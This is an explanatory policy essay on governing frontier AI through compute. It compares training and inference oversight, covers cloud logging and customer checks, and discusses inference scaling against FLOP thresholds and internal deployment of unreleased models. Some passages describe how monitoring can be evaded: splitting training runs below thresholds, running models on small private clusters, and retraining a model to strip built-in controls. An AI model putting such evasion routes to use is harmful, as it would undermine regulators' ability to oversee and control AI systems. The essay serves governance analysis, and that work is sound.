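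Serving Kimi K2.6 to a million people at once would take about 1,150 racks of GB200 chips, or some 200,000 H100-equivalents, assuming about 870 users per rack. An operator could spread these racks over hundreds of small sites, but a public service would hardly be secret, because its customers have to be able to find it.

Private use is easier to hide. Sixteen GB200 chips can run a model as large as Kimi K3, and they use only about 1/300 of the power of the smallest sites that satellites reliably detect.

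### Why training is the better place to step in

Large training runs are rare compared with the use of the models they produce. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Early supporters of thresholds had only a handful in mind, and Epoch AI points out that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. But OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and no authority could examine what each of them does.

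Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, say in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. The article adds that the fibre links between sites need large, easily noticed construction projects, though reinforcement learning may need fewer of them.

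Timing matters even more. A developer has to set aside the chips before training starts, and a large run then takes weeks or months. A regulator that knows about the run can demand safeguards or stop it before the model is finished. Once the model exists, someone with the files can send a copy elsewhere in less than half an hour.

Developers who start from another company's model give much less warning. Cursor built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot, so a regulator who watched only for long pretraining runs would have had to notice Moonshot's run, in another country.

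### What happens once people can copy the model

After a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't see who runs them or take them back. Other companies can serve the model from their own data centres, and individuals can run it on private hardware. A company loses control in a similar way if the parameters are stolen, though the thief may be the only outsider with a copy.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. If that continues, a regulator who controls access to a new closed model has about four months before people can download something comparable.

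*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI when people use it, and concludes that further training can remove the controls built into a model. Controls outside the model can survive. For example, a cloud company can still close a customer's account, but that doesn't affect a copy running on the customer's own computers.

The best reason to concentrate on training is that, before release, a government can deal with one developer and one set of files. Afterwards it may have to find thousands of copies, each of which works without the others. A government could also intervene at release, but only if the developer obeys the law and protects the files from theft.

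### What the companies serving models know

When a model stays on its developer's or a cloud partner's servers, inference can be easier to understand than training. A power meter may show that a site is training a model, but not what the model will be able to do. A company that serves a model knows which model it is, who pays to use it and, if it stores their prompts, what customers asked.

Ansari examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four count the tokens in every request, including the hidden ones that a model generates while reasoning, and can link requests to an account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain powerful models. Fifteen of the twenty methods rely on technology that at least one large provider already uses commercially.

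That rating covers only whether the technology exists. In Ansari's analysis, none of the methods is adequate if a capable state runs the service itself and wants to deceive the monitor. The records also show only which region a request passed through and don't prove which chips handled it. Special hardware could certify which model produced an answer, but none of the four companies offers this for its hosted models. An outside authority therefore has to trust the provider or inspect its systems.

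Publicly available models produce some independent evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) mentions reports from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. A training run produces almost no such evidence, because only the developer's staff can try the model.

### Checking a cloud company's customers

Governments could require cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this for customers renting enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes a similar US Commerce Department proposal for customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

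The laws that California and New York later passed contain no such duty. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 also covered companies that provide computing power.

Hyperdimensional argues against publishing a threshold because people can use it to work out how finely to split a training run to avoid the check. Heim and Pilz, like Seferis and Fist, think cloud companies could expose such splits by sharing information. Sharing information works better for monitoring training than inference, because training customers are few and rent many chips for a long time. Ansari points out that inference customers send huge numbers of small requests, often from programs. One person can also spread requests over many accounts.

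How much a cloud company can see depends on what it sells. If customers send requests to a model the company hosts, the company can record each one. If they rent bare servers and install their own model, the company sees the bill, the number of chips and the traffic, but not necessarily the model or the requests.

Checks designed for training would miss most of these renters. At 30% of peak speed, sixteen GB200 chips would take about 16 months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold Seferis and Fist suggested for such checks. A customer could therefore run Kimi K3 on the chips for a year without reaching the threshold.

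Lowering the threshold would bring in many ordinary businesses, and checking their identities still wouldn't show what they do with the model. To learn that, a person or program has to read their requests. Monitoring a training run exposes one company's trade secrets, whereas monitoring inference can expose the medical questions, legal problems and private conversations of millions of people. Ansari notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

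Counting tokens is less intrusive than reading customers' text. It can show that a customer's use has suddenly risen a thousandfold, but not whether the customer is designing a weapon or translating thousands of books. Some business customers can arrange for OpenAI not to keep their text, which protects confidential work but leaves less to examine if something goes wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to keep basic records for everyone and read the text only when there is reason to suspect misuse, though that depends on how well the basic records reveal it.

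### When more inference makes a model more capable

A model can often solve harder problems if it generates more text before answering, or makes many attempts and picks the best. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that this weakens rules based on training-compute thresholds. A model below a threshold could perform like one above it if given enough computing power during use.

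Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining. The table shows what this would mean for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP if each further tenfold increase in inference helps as much as the last.

| Inference per task | Equivalent increase in pretraining | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3 to 10 times | 3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP |
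| 100 times as much | 9 to 100 times | 9 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10,000 times as much | 81 to 10,000 times | 8 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP |

Ord's example is a 10²⁴ FLOP model that matches a 10²⁷ FLOP model by using 10,000 times as much inference, which is around the middle of the last range. At the lower end of that range, the same model wouldn't match one trained at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The table's assumption is also generous, because the gains often level off after inference has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. But companies have since found ways to go further. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

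A model can improve a lot with little additional training compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks o1 was probably GPT-4o with a little extra training and much longer reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, but neither would add much to a count of training FLOP. Tools such as web search and code execution can improve results further without any training.

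Ord accepts that compute thresholds can still be useful, because heavily trained models benefit from extra inference too, and the most capable systems are still likely to use a lot of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* had already recommended in 2024 that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, requires them to account for inference compute when they assess a model.

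These replies work if a regulator wants to find the most capable models, but they are weaker if it wants to find every model that can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. A model can be far behind the frontier and still be able to do that.

The cost of using extra computing for inference mainly limits widespread use. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters normally needs 1,000 tokens for an answer, and someone uses 10,000 times as much computing on one hard task. That takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 80 minutes on one H100 running at 10% of its peak speed. A small group could afford to do this many times. Doing a million such tasks a day would take the equivalent of about 58,000 H100s, enough to attract attention.

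Ord makes a similar distinction about stolen models. If good performance requires a lot of inference, a thief who wants to run a large business gains less from the parameters, because the business still needs chips to run that inference. A thief who wants help with only a few tasks gains more, because even a weaker model may be good enough with extra inference.

Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold. The rules could cover models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, as well as models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP whose developers have trained them to use large amounts of inference. This would catch more of the relevant models, but someone would have to decide which ones meet the inference condition. The alternative is to test what models can do when given plenty of inference. That measures the danger more directly, but the regulator first has to know that the model exists.

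Inference can also improve the next model permanently. A developer can let a model use extra inference to produce better answers, train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the cycle, a process Ord calls iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. In each round it played 25,000 games against itself, searching through many possible moves, and then learned to predict the moves that the search had found. After 72 hours it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The final version played at a professional level even without search.

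Using inference to improve a Go program is much easier than using it to improve a general language model, because Go has clear rules and a clear winner. In October 2025 Ord knew of no company that had succeeded with language models. If a company does succeed, much of the work will be inference on its own servers, and outsiders may not learn how capable the model has become until the company releases it.

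### Models that only their developers use

A company can use a model for months without offering it to customers. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment, where the model does real work only inside the organisation that developed it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally first. Anthropic made its Mythos Preview model available internally at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

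The computing may happen in a well-known data centre owned by a well-known company. Outsiders can answer the first two questions in the table but not the last two. The model has no customers who could describe it, and its power use may look much like that of a public service. Kwon and Casper add that staff often use versions without the usual safeguards and may let these versions access private code or start training runs.

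A developer could use an unreleased model for its own research on a very large scale. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the year-end level. A tenth of that could run about 420,000 copies of an AI assistant at once, if each copy needed as much computing as one user of Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's own models may need more computing per copy, but even a fraction of that many copies could do a great deal of research. If this research speeds up the development of the next model, it affects the public long before people can use either model.

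Several laws and proposals address internal use, but they differ in what they reveal. The table draws on Kwon and Casper and on a summary of the laws by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Rule | Status | What it would reveal about internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Summaries of the developer's own risk assessments, normally every three months |
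| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar summaries, and a register of large developers |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar summaries, and yearly audits of whether the developer followed the required procedures |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The developer's general safety framework and serious incidents, but a detailed report on a model only before it goes on the market |
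| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in September 2025 | Code, data and parameters on request, but penalties apply only after a release |

California's law comes closest to regular monitoring. But the state receives summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify them. The law also doesn't define what it means to use a model "extensively", or specify which changes to a model require new information between reports, even though a company can keep retraining an internal model without giving it a new version number. The auditors in Illinois will check whether a company followed its procedures, but not whether its models are safe.

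European law is less clear. Ord writes that the AI Act's threshold leads to oversight only when a company places a model on the European market. Kwon and Casper think the Act can also cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for systems made solely for scientific research. But METR notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A company that uses a model to develop its successor could try to rely on this exclusion.

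Some companies have begun to publish more voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well staff can oversee those systems, and how the company divides its computing power. A regulator can't work out that division from satellite images or a site's total power use, but so far the figures come from the company itself.

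To make such figures more trustworthy, Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation requiring evaluators inside AI companies. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. A regulator could enforce this wait only if it knew when the internal work began, which is hard to determine without people or trustworthy records inside the company.
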